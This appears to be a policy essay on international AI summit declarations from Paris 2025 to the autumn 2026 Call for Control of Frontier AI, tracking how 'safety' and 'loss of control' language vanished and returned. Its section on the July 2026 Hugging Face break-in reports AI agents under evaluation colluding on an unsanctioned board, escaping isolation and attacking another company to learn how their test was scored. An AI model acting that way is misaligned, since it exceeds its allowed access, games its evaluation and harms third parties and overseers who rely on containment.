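Asked why France had replaced "Safety" with "Action" in the title, Bouverot said that talk of safety tends to concentrate on risks and so keeps people from being "on the front foot". "Action" was meant to show that governments were "not just meeting to meet" after two summits. She wanted no further voluntary commitments from companies, and preferred that they publish how they measured up to technical standards. She also doubted that discussions of frontier models meant much to ordinary citizens, who would rather hear how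 AI could help detect cancer or improve schools. She said representatives of countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia kept asking how they could take part in AI.

Another of her answers helps explain why the hosts had so little interest in thresholds. She argued that chatbots were not critical systems, because someone who loses access to one is annoyed but doesn't miss a flight. In her view, governments should look at particular uses, such as AI in aviation, and apply the procedures those industries already have. This places the danger in what people do with a model, whereas the Seoul ministers had placed it in the model's capabilities, whatever product it ends up in. Bouverot's approach works well for a faulty tool in an aircraft or a hospital, but much less well for a model that helps an amateur make a pathogen, because no single industry's regulator would be responsible for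 that.

Transformer reported before the summit that she had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. At the opening ceremony, according to China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025), she said it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world". That sentence doesn't name existential risk, but delegates who knew her earlier comments had little doubt that she was referring to it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on extreme AI risks who attended, took it that way in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank.

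"No evidence" can mean that something has not happened yet, or that nothing suggests it could. The first claim was defensible in early 2025 if it referred to a catastrophe. Transformer disputed the second, citing growing experimental evidence that models could deceive and pursue goals their makers had not intended. The experts at the Bletchley roundtable on loss of control had also put the burden of proof on ruling out an existential threat, and recorded that there was too little evidence to do so.

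Bouverot's position was less absolute than the phrase suggests. Her opinion article *Bending AI development towards shared progress* (Bouverot, 2025) listed "a loss of control" among the concerns that AI raises, along with concentrated power, lost jobs and environmental damage. The Pakistani newspaper The News (2025) quoted her as saying that the organisers did not want to talk "only about the risks" when there was a "very real opportunity aspect as well". France also set up an equivalent of an AI safety institute a week before the summit. In *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025), a policy analyst recalls that France and China had issued a joint declaration in May 2024 that dealt with safety and existential risks. France would publish a text containing "loss of control" in November 2026.

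The hosts also had economic reasons, which they stated openly. Bouverot's article called the summit a "unique opportunity" to show off French innovation and announce investments, and Macron used it to announce €109 billion in investments. France also had a national champion to protect, Mistral, which develops open models and was worth more than $6 billion. Neuillé notes that the government had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act because it feared harming such companies. A declaration that dwelt on the dangers of frontier models would not have helped France promote its AI industry or protect Mistral.

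Ó hÉigeartaigh also cites a report in The Times, published during the summit, that the United States had insisted on a statement with no reference to existential risk, environmental impacts or the United Nations. The final text refers to both the environment and the United Nations, so France turned down two of those demands. Meeting the third required no change, because the draft of 30 January already did not mention existential risk. France had settled on its approach by July 2024, more than three months before Donald Trump's election, so the United States is unlikely to have caused the omission, though American opposition would have made it hard to reverse.

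### Who signed, and when

On 11 February 2025, The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* reported 58 countries. LBC, a British broadcaster, reported the same total, made up of 57 countries and the Vatican, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. The correct total may be 57, because the published list has 58 numbered entries for states but includes Estonia twice. Reports of 60 countries, such as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, seem to have counted the two regional bodies as countries.

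The French presidency said on the same day that others could still join, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Some evidently did. The conference organiser Climate Action later counted 63 signatories (61 countries and the two regional bodies), and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64. The published list also includes organisations that are not governments, such as the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face and a European consumers' federation.

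### Two refusals for different reasons

The American government gave no formal explanation, as the Law Gazette noted. Its objections have to be inferred from press reports and from the speech by Vice President JD Vance, who warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. CSIS writes that the United States reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral bodies and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. None of these objections was that the text ignored catastrophic risk. If the report in The Times is correct, the Americans wanted existential risk kept out of the statement.

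A spokesman explained the British government's decision not to sign in City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*, saying that the government "agreed with much" of the declaration but thought the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Lord Vallance, a minister, repeated these reasons to the House of Lords on 26 February, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. Baroness Twycross, another minister, gave them again in a letter of 24 July (Twycross, 2025).

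Many people doubted that this explanation was complete. The British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had told reporters on the first day of the summit that Britain was still negotiating. He also called the United States an "unignorable force". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" which parts of the text the government disagreed with. In the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, the philosopher John Tasioulas attributed the refusal partly to strategic alignment with Washington and partly to a long-standing British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. The government denied following the Americans. In LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025), Downing Street maintained that the text did not reflect its policy on opportunity or security. The minister responsible for AI was vaguer,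 telling MLex that there were areas "we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*).

Britain's stated reason is at least consistent with its decision, days after the summit, to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and emphasise chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The Paris statement does not use the word "security", and its note on civil uses excludes military AI. But models built for civilian use can help terrorists and hackers, so a text limited to civil AI could still have addressed that danger. British officials did not publicly object that the statement left out loss of control and existential risk. They signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, which suggests that they did not object to the summit as a whole.

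Some safety advocates nevertheless treated the refusals as support for AI safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, reproduced a post by the commentator Daniel Eth, who was "proud" of both countries for rejecting a statement that sidelined biological weapons and loss of control. Eth's objections to the text were accurate, but neither government had given them as its reason for refusing.

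### Outrage, disappointment and some relief

On the summit's first day, Max Tegmark, FLI's president and a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that the leaked draft seemed "optimized to antagonize" the American and British governments. In the post, quoted by the newsletter (Roughly) Daily, he argued that it would offend the Americans by its attention to diversity, gender and disinformation, and the British by ignoring the consensus on "smarter-than-human AI systems" that he believed Bletchley had produced. He was right that both would refuse to sign, but later reporting fits his account of the American motive better than his account of the British one. He also somewhat overstated the Bletchley consensus, since the declaration made there refers to problems of control but not to systems smarter than people.

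Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". He found this especially hard to excuse when the heads of leading AI companies admitted that what they were building might end all life. One of them, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

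Other critics cared less about extinction than about the draft's lack of substance. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, pointed out that it contained nothing concrete on technical research or on government testing of models. Nick Moës, who directs the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, praised the energy observatory and found the public-interest platform "promising". He still wanted stronger international efforts against "systemic risks and group-based harms".

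Supporters of the wider agenda had a reasonable case. In *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit*, New America, a Washington think tank that took part, welcomed the effort to include the "Global Majority", the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America where most people live, and singled out a speech by Marsha Caddle, the technology minister of Barbados. The Oxford commentators were glad to see governments turn from existential threats to human rights, sustainability and the future of work. Paris gave two such problems, energy and jobs, an observatory each, which Bletchley had not done.

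Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, gave the bluntest defence of the omission in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025). Tegmark had complained that Paris "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley, and MacCarthy welcomed that outcome. He argued that policymakers had adopted the flexible term "AI safety" because they were embarrassed to endorse fears of extinction but afraid to dismiss them. He thought these fears then distracted from real dangers, such as amateurs making biological weapons, large-scale disinformation and new kinds of cyberattack. He wanted testing institutes to keep working on those dangers, and regretted that the United States and Britain had not signed the Paris statement.

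MacCarthy's argument supports leaving out extinction, but it is a poor fit for the text he was defending. Of the dangers on his list, the Paris statement covers only disinformation. It dropped biological weapons and cyberattacks, which the Bletchley governments had named as their chief worries. It also dropped loss of control and any mention of the testing that MacCarthy thought essential. Present harms did not gain much from the change. Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion of them "notably muted" at the summit, and Transformer observed that on energy and work the statement only set up bodies to study the subject. Much of the attention that catastrophic risk lost in Paris went to investment. On the last day, Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) described thousands of entrepreneurs at a business event across the city that resembled a start-up fair more than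 the earlier safety meetings, though labour leaders had voiced concern about workers at the main venue.

Work on the dangers continued elsewhere. During the summit, organisations gave presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris, and CSIS found some side events devoted to loss of human control. In late April Tegmark organised a meeting in Singapore where experts agreed on areas of work to contain dangers such as loss of control and easily accessible biological weapons. *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust* (The Star, 2025) quotes him as saying the mood was "exactly the opposite of Paris".

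Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that campaigners should not try to return the next summit's focus to extreme risks. He thought a meeting in India that combined extreme risks, economic growth, inclusion and present harms would produce weak results on all of them. He preferred a dedicated channel for the few countries with the most advanced AI, similar to the first of FLI's two tracks, and expected the US government to accept a narrow focus on security more readily than broad regulation. Some European officials went further and told CSIS they were considering asking for the summits to end.

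## New Delhi, February 2026: a declaration without the word "risk"

A year after Paris, India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The declaration left out both extreme risks and present harms, and so avoided the weak compromise that Ó hÉigeartaigh had predicted. The official text (Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "harm", "control", "frontier", "governance" or "rights".

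### Seven pillars, and ten uses of "voluntary"

The preamble calls the advent of AI "an inflection point" and says that today's choices will shape the world "that future generations will inherit". People who fear extinction describe the stakes in much the same way, but the preamble does not mention that the choices could turn out badly. Seven short passages follow, one for each "chakra", or pillar, of the summit.

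| Pillar | What the governments emphasise | Initiatives attached |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | Cheaper and wider access to what countries need to develop and use AI | A charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | The "unprecedented potential" of wide adoption | Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying successful uses of AI |
| Secure and Trusted AI | Trust as a condition for economic and social benefits | Trusted AI Commons, a platform for technical tools and benchmarks, with a guidance note |
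| Science | Fewer barriers to research infrastructure | A network of scientific institutions |
| Access for Social Empowerment | Access to knowledge, services and opportunities | A platform for exchanging good practice |
| Human Capital | Skills, retraining and AI literacy | Principles for retraining and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | Energy-efficient and affordable systems | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook |

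The governments mostly recognise that something is important and take note of a related initiative. Their clearest promise about their own conduct is to "work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, "while respecting national sovereignty". The word "voluntary" occurs ten times and "non-binding" three times. Even the network of scientific institutions and the principles for retraining workers are given such a label, although both were unlikely to be mistaken for law.

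The pillar on "Secure and Trusted AI" comes nearest to the subject of the first summits. The governments write that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", but they don't say what those aspects are. The phrase could cover hackers who steal a model or terrorists who use one to make a weapon. It is harder to apply to a system that escapes its developer's control, because "security" usually means protection against hostile people. The governments also recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". A government could cite that last phrase to support a law, but only if the law also helped innovation.

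The organisers had used the word "safe" earlier in the preparations. According to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, the summit had a working group on "Safe and Trusted AI", which proposed an "AI Safety Commons" for sharing ways to test systems. The Trusted AI Commons in the declaration is probably the same project under another name. The change came before the summit, since the draft the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February already had the final wording. Singh and colleagues write that India did not push for safety to appear in the declaration. That suggests the host was content with the omission, though another government may have asked for it.

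Some press summaries made the declaration sound more protective than it is. Nolan listed ethical safeguards and transparency among its ambitions, but neither term appears in it. An AFP report carried by Free Malaysia Today described a "cautious tone" on dangers ranging from misinformation and surveillance to new pathogens, but the declaration mentions none of these.

### What India wanted from the summit

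India was the first host from the Global South, and its government wanted to discuss questions that earlier hosts had treated as secondary. Singh and colleagues describe these as how AI can reach the "last mile", the people whom new technology usually reaches last, and who controls the resources needed to build it. The United States and China together hold roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan. A related worry was that the leading developers of frontier models would shape the rules for countries that mostly use their products.

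India could also point to the public digital systems for identity and payments that it had built over the previous decade, which reach most of its 1.4 billion people. The French president recalled in his speech, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026), that a street vendor in Mumbai could not open a bank account ten years earlier and now takes instant payments by phone. Indian officials hoped to spread AI in the same way, through cheap services in local languages, without first building the world's most capable model. Amitabh Kant, who had been India's chief negotiator at the G20, said that "battles for new technology are never won by the first mover", Asianet Newsable reported.

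For a government with these aims, the greatest danger is that its citizens will be left out. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) found the same fear in much of the world: that cost, regulation or unsuitable systems will exclude people. Poorer countries had their own interest in access before India took it up, though whether they are right to put it first is a larger question.

The summit was also an advertisement for India. The organisers opened it to the public, and estimates of attendance range from 300,000 to 600,000. The technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026), a TIME article, describes the event, like the one in Paris, as being as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting. Long warnings about AI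 would have been awkward at either event.

### Safeguards in the speeches

On 19 February, several leaders spoke about dangers that the declaration would not mention. The German broadcaster DW presented the speeches of Macron and Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, as calls for safety (Kapoor, 2026, *India AI summit*). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned that AI "done wrong" could cause harm. At the opening, Vaishnaw had called for "collective solutions for mitigating risks", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).

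In *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (PMIndia, 2026), Modi compared AI with nuclear power, which had proved both destructive and useful, and called for "robust oversight", labels on AI-generated content and special care for children. He came close to discussing loss of control when he said to "give AI the open sky, but keep the command in our own hands". He gave the example of satellite navigation, which suggests a route but leaves the decision to the driver. This is sound advice about a tool that does what people tell it, but it doesn't address a system that resists correction. He later divided people into those who see fear in AI and those who see fortune, and declared that "India does not see fear in AI".

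Macron spoke of safeguards mainly for children and personal data. He defended Europe as both a place for investment and a "safe space", described French plans to ban social networks for children under 15, and invited India to join a coalition on the subject. Both leaders therefore spoke mostly about harms that people already suffer. The declaration omits these harms too, with nothing about children, deepfakes or privacy.

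Sam Altman of OpenAI told the summit that early forms of superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, might be only a couple of years away, and he warned of a global totalitarian regime if control of AI became too concentrated. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person across most tasks, could arrive within five years. Perrigo notes that the hall was more than half empty when they spoke, because the organisers had restricted entry at short notice. Their remarks were unlikely to have influenced the declaration, since officials had settled the wording more than a week earlier.

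### Why Washington endorsed this text and not the last one

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. On 20 February, the day before the declaration came out, he told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" stifles competition, entrenches the leading companies and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy. He approved of the summits' move from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but suspected that much of it was cosmetic. He advised countries against joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

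The United States then endorsed a declaration that many people would call purely symbolic. Kratsios did not mention it in his speech, so the reasons have to be inferred, but the wording explains a good deal. An opponent of global governance can accept a text that creates no authority and never uses the word "governance". The text also omits "inclusive", "diversity", "environment" and any reference to the UN's work on AI, the kinds of language the Americans had reportedly objected to in Paris. Brookings suggested that the endorsement might show some openness to voluntary cooperation. That is possible, but a government can also sign such a text simply because it has nothing to lose by doing so.

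American companies also stood to gain from a declaration in favour of "wide-scale adoption". Kratsios had come to promote a programme for exporting American chips, cloud services and models, and he announced new public financing for developing countries that wanted to buy them. He also announced a branch of the Peace Corps, the American volunteer service, to help public services use AI. His idea of "real AI sovereignty" was that countries should own and run the best technology available, and he expected them to buy much of it from the United States.

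Washington also had reasons to please its host. *India and the United States* (Raja Mohan, 2026) describes how the two countries renewed their technology relationship after a turbulent 2025. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for semiconductors and AI, and the two governments issued a separate statement on AI. Although the summit declaration omitted the word "risk", the two governments used their own statement to warn, according to NDTV's *India, US Unveil Ambitious AI Pact To Shape Global Tech Order*, that the greatest risk to democratic societies was failing to lead in AI, not the speed of its advance.

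That approach later attracted other governments. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, a multi-country text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, favours an approach that "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation". By late June 2026, 35 nations had signed a joint statement on AI opportunity, according to an American official quoted in the South Asian Herald (2026).

### One day's delay and ninety states

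Journalists had expected the declaration on Friday 20 February, but the Indian government told AFP it was delaying the release until Saturday to collect as many endorsers as possible. Vaishnaw had predicted at least 70. AFP counted 86 countries on the day of release, and more joined afterwards. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs has 92 entries: 90 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor regions. Singh and colleagues report 92 countries plus the two organisations, which seems to count the organisations twice.

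Russia and Ukraine are both on the list, and so are Iran and Israel. China endorsed the text although it was, in Perrigo's words, "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year. Singh and colleagues take this breadth as proof that a country from the Global South can set the terms of a major negotiation on technology and win wide assent. India did achieve that, but the length of the list is weak evidence of how far the endorsers agree. According to the same essays, only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the charter on the diffusion of AI, a voluntary document that all 92 had taken note of.

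Britain's endorsement is harder to explain than America's. British ministers had criticized the Paris statement as inadequate on security and governance, but the New Delhi declaration has only a very vague passage on security and offers no clarity on governance at all. If those had been Britain's only objections in 2025, it should have had trouble with this declaration too.

### What the developers promised

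On 19 February Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which developers signed separately from the governments' declaration. Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories. *The Big Picture* (2026), by the Washington consultancy The Asia Group, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Canadian company Cohere, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen.

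The companies promised to study how people use their systems and to publish anonymous, aggregated results by the next summit. Governments could use such figures to see which jobs and skills AI is changing. The companies also promised to improve how they test their models in different languages and cultural settings, especially those that existing tests neglect. The Indian ministry left them "flexibility" in choosing tools and methods. They are expected to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima process, a voluntary disclosure scheme that the G7 set up and the OECD runs.

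Neither promise concerns catastrophic risk. The New Delhi commitments have almost the same title as Seoul's Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but with "Impact" in place of "Safety". Perrigo observed that they make no overt mention of the earlier summits' work on risk. They do not cancel the Seoul promises, but they contain no request for the companies to show whether they have kept them.

The language commitment still addresses a real problem. A model that performs well in English may give worse medical or legal advice in a language with little training data, and its developer may not notice without testing. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the commitment the first of its kind and credit years of research and advocacy for it, but note that it is non-binding. Tests in more languages might also expose weak safeguards against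 dangerous requests, although the companies promised to examine effectiveness, not safeguards specifically.

In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, the Partnership on AI welcomed the prospect of real-world usage data, which it had long recommended. Outsiders can learn from such data how many programmers use a model and for what, but much less about whether the model could deceive its operators, because developers have to test for that directly, preferably before release.

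### Critics who wanted different things

Many of the summit's critics focused on harms other than extinction. Amnesty International complained that the summit had secured no concrete commitments to stop "destructive practices" by governments and companies. The examples it gave, reported in JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026), were predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated decisions about welfare. Amnesty had also signed the 2023 open letter against Bletchley's focus on existential risk. The New Delhi summit dropped that subject but still did not secure the protections Amnesty wanted.

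The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, thought the summit promised "little more than spectacle". Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, told Perrigo that she was still waiting for discussions of lost jobs, power infrastructure and the effects on artists. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She took the American endorsement as a sign that the agenda was "AI-industry approved", according to Free Malaysia Today. Her inference is plausible because the declaration gives no company a reason to object, but that does not show that companies wrote or shaped the text.

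People concerned with catastrophic risk had a related complaint. Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, told Nolan that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever" in the corridors, but that none of this appeared in the official outcome. AI Safety Connect, a group that promotes international cooperation on safety, gathered about 250 officials, company representatives and researchers in the city on 18 February and ran a ministerial-level panel during the main proceedings. Cyrus Hodes, one of the group's founders, complained that "the word safety keeps missing from the title" of the summits and, he feared, from their agenda. Bengio presented the new *International AI Safety Report* in New Delhi, but the declaration does not mention it.

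Stuart Russell was milder about New Delhi than he had been about Paris. He told AFP that the new commitments were "not completely inconsequential", and that what mattered most was that there were any at all. He hoped governments would build on them to reach binding agreements to protect their peoples. The fate of the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds gives some reason to doubt that they will. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) looked to the UN's new global dialogue on AI, which Kratsios had singled out for criticism, to supply the accountability that the declaration lacks.

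Others thought the change of subject was overdue. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing start-up Humane Intelligence, liked the summit's motto, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". She told Perrigo that no AI summit in the West could have credibly used it, and she was glad to see welfare and human flourishing treated as serious topics. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, saw "real hunger" among countries and communities for open AI adapted to their own cultures. Singh and colleagues argue that the summit established development as a proper basis for cooperation on AI, rather than something to take up only after safety. These views support adding development to the agenda, and a government could accept them while still taking catastrophic risk seriously and wanting a sentence about loss of control.

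Some observers doubted that the wording mattered much while so few countries build frontier models. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told TIME that development is concentrated in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, so other governments have little leverage to force a global conversation. Dick Schoof, then prime minister of the Netherlands, had argued the opposite at the AI Safety Connect meeting, saying that the "middle powers" make up most of the world economy, supply essential parts of the AI industry and are "not powerless spectators". Three days later, his government and most other middle powers endorsed a declaration that makes no demands on the United States, China or the companies based there.

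## September to December 2026: loss of control returns to joint statements

Seven months after the New Delhi summit, leaders and ministers from twenty countries signed a statement that AI must remain under human control. Diplomacy that spring had given little sign of this. The declaration that the G7's digital ministers issued in Paris on 29 May 2026 opened by calling digital technologies "a driver of innovation and prosperity", language that would have fit in the New Delhi text. Then, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

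### The break-in at Hugging Face

During a cybersecurity evaluation of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, many of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* OpenAI had supposedly isolated the agents, but about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

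The agents were acting outside human direction, which is half of what loss of control means. Whether people could readily have stopped them is a separate question, and a break-in at one company falls far short of a catastrophe. The agents also had a more modest aim than the systems described in the discarded Bletchley draft, which had warned of AI that seeks to increase its own influence. A sceptic could say that OpenAI had set its agents a hacking test and failed to contain them. People who fear extinction would answer that their argument does not depend on malice, and that a system that breaks into a company to learn how a test works has already put its goal ahead of the limits people set.

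Either way, politicians now had an incident to cite. Before the 2025 Paris summit, the French envoy Anne Bouverot had reportedly said there was "no evidence" for catastrophic risks. The break-in did not disprove her claim, but it made loss of control harder to dismiss as "science fiction".

In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, warned on X of a 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" over the next decade. Another Anthropic researcher resigned over what he considered reckless safety risks, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The same month, Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would slow down too. When both men signed the extinction statement in 2023, FLI complained that the laboratories were not slowing down.

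Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, argued in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that "we" would have stepped in if the heads of three arms manufacturers had said they were losing control of their products. The comparison fairly points out a double standard, but Norway can't close the leading AI developers as it could a Norwegian arms factory, because none of them is Norwegian. Støre was already in close contact with colleagues abroad, and they published a joint text five days later.

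### What the leaders called for

Støre and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The signatories first describe the benefits of AI, then warn of "serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". They refer to recent cases in which AI systems got into real-world systems, but don't name OpenAI or Hugging Face. Their central claim is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

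They ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

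The Call describes the harm in milder terms than the Bletchley Declaration. It uses neither "catastrophic" nor "existential", only "serious" where the Declaration has "serious, even catastrophic". But it asks for much more. The Bletchley governments had resolved mainly to understand the risks, and no summit declaration had proposed a new international body to check on frontier models.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that the leaders wanted mandatory testing before release. The word "mandatory" appears in their request to companies about the companies' own protocols, but a company can make a test mandatory only for itself, and a legal duty would have to come from governments. The leaders' request to governments mentions standards and transparency but not legislation. Some leaders may well have had laws in mind, but the wording doesn't commit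 any of them to passing one.

Testing before release might not have prevented the break-in either, because it happened during a test. The Seoul ministers had left a similar gap in 2024 by limiting their planned frameworks to models that were "commercially or publicly available". A capable agent can do damage while its developer is still finding out what it can do, so secure containment matters from the start of training, but the Call includes no specific request about it.

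The Call proposes that states meet when a system crosses a threshold. The experts who met before the 2025 Paris summit had left open what should happen in that case. A meeting is a modest response compared with halting development, but it would at least bring a technical finding into diplomacy. The proposal also presupposes that somebody has defined the thresholds, and the leaders don't say who should.

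In the same short statement, the leaders wrote that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Unequal access had been India's main concern in New Delhi, and addressing it may have made the text easier for Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan to sign.

### Twenty countries, twenty-one or twenty-two

Reports differ on how many countries signed the Call. The list at launch has 22 names from 20 countries, including Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission, and both the president and the prime minister of Finland. The official figure in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) is also 22 leaders from 20 countries. FLI reported 22 countries, apparently by counting each name as a country. A day later, Stanciuc reported 21 countries and the Commission. She may have counted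 Finland twice, or another country may have joined overnight, since the statement remained open.

Foreign ministers, rather than heads of state or government, signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ten of the 20 countries had endorsed the Bletchley text, and nine of those ten, including Germany, Canada and Singapore, had also endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February. The tenth, Türkiye, was missing from the lists in both Paris and New Delhi. So at least nine governments endorsed, in the same year, a declaration that doesn't contain the word "risk" and a statement that is almost entirely about risk.

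Stanciuc named the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed by 22 September. The headline of *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, in the French trade publication Le Monde Informatique, mentioned France's absence. The United States and China matter most, because the companies with the strongest models are based there. The Call was therefore a request by middle powers about products made in other countries. Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, had argued in New Delhi that middle powers were not powerless, and his successor, Rob Jetten, signed the Call.

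### The General Assembly and the Trump-Xi summit

On the day the Call came out, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face attack, according to *Statement*, the FLI president's response to the week's events (Aguirre, 2026). The governments that signed the 2025 Paris statement had supported this panel but left out the *International AI Safety Report*.

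In his farewell address as secretary-general on 22 September, António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI and warned against killer robots. Macron and Stubb argued for stronger controls. Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Michael Kratsios had taken the same position in New Delhi, so neither the summer's incident nor the warnings from American companies had changed the White House's position.

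The next day the Security Council held a briefing on AI with Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. The ambassadors heard from both the company whose agents had carried out the attack and the company those agents had attacked. Aguirre writes that the three called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These proposals were close to what the Call had asked of governments and would not forbid companies to build anything. FLI wanted much more, including licences and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities.

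Aguirre also praised dozens of leaders for demanding action on "catastrophic risks". The Call's wording went no further than "serious", though some of the speeches in New York may have made that demand.

Trump then received Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington. In his opening remarks on 24 September, Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI is "always under human control". This is nearly the central demand of the Call, which China had not signed. His remark suggests that a government can share the principle without wanting the institution, or without wanting to join a text that others wrote.

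The White House said the two governments had set up a channel for talks about the risks and benefits of AI and planned another exchange for November. Trump's agreement to this was consistent with his UN speech three days earlier, because the channel creates no authority over either country. The channel is narrower than what the Call proposes, since it involves only the two governments and the announcement did not mention testing or thresholds.

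Analysts who spoke to ABC News disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is, but thought extinction or AI-assisted terrorism would threaten both countries. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have declared AI valuable for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Earlier that month, Trump had told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins."

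The White House also announced that both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred label. Researchers use the word much more narrowly, for a system that outthinks everyone, and much of the argument for existential risk concerns systems of that kind. According to *What's In A Name?...*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), American agencies must use the new term for AI under an executive order of 29 September, but AI's legal definition is unchanged. The label also appears in the title of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from the same day. A future declaration on the risks of "super intelligence" could therefore be about either a chatbot or superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

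### The Paris declaration of 9 November

Macron did not sign the Call at its launch, but seven weeks later he produced his own text. He brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and by video, on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. He wrote on X that the rapid advance of AI brought real risks to collective security, and that people had already seen this happen. In February 2025 he had presided over a summit whose statement named no danger more serious than false information.

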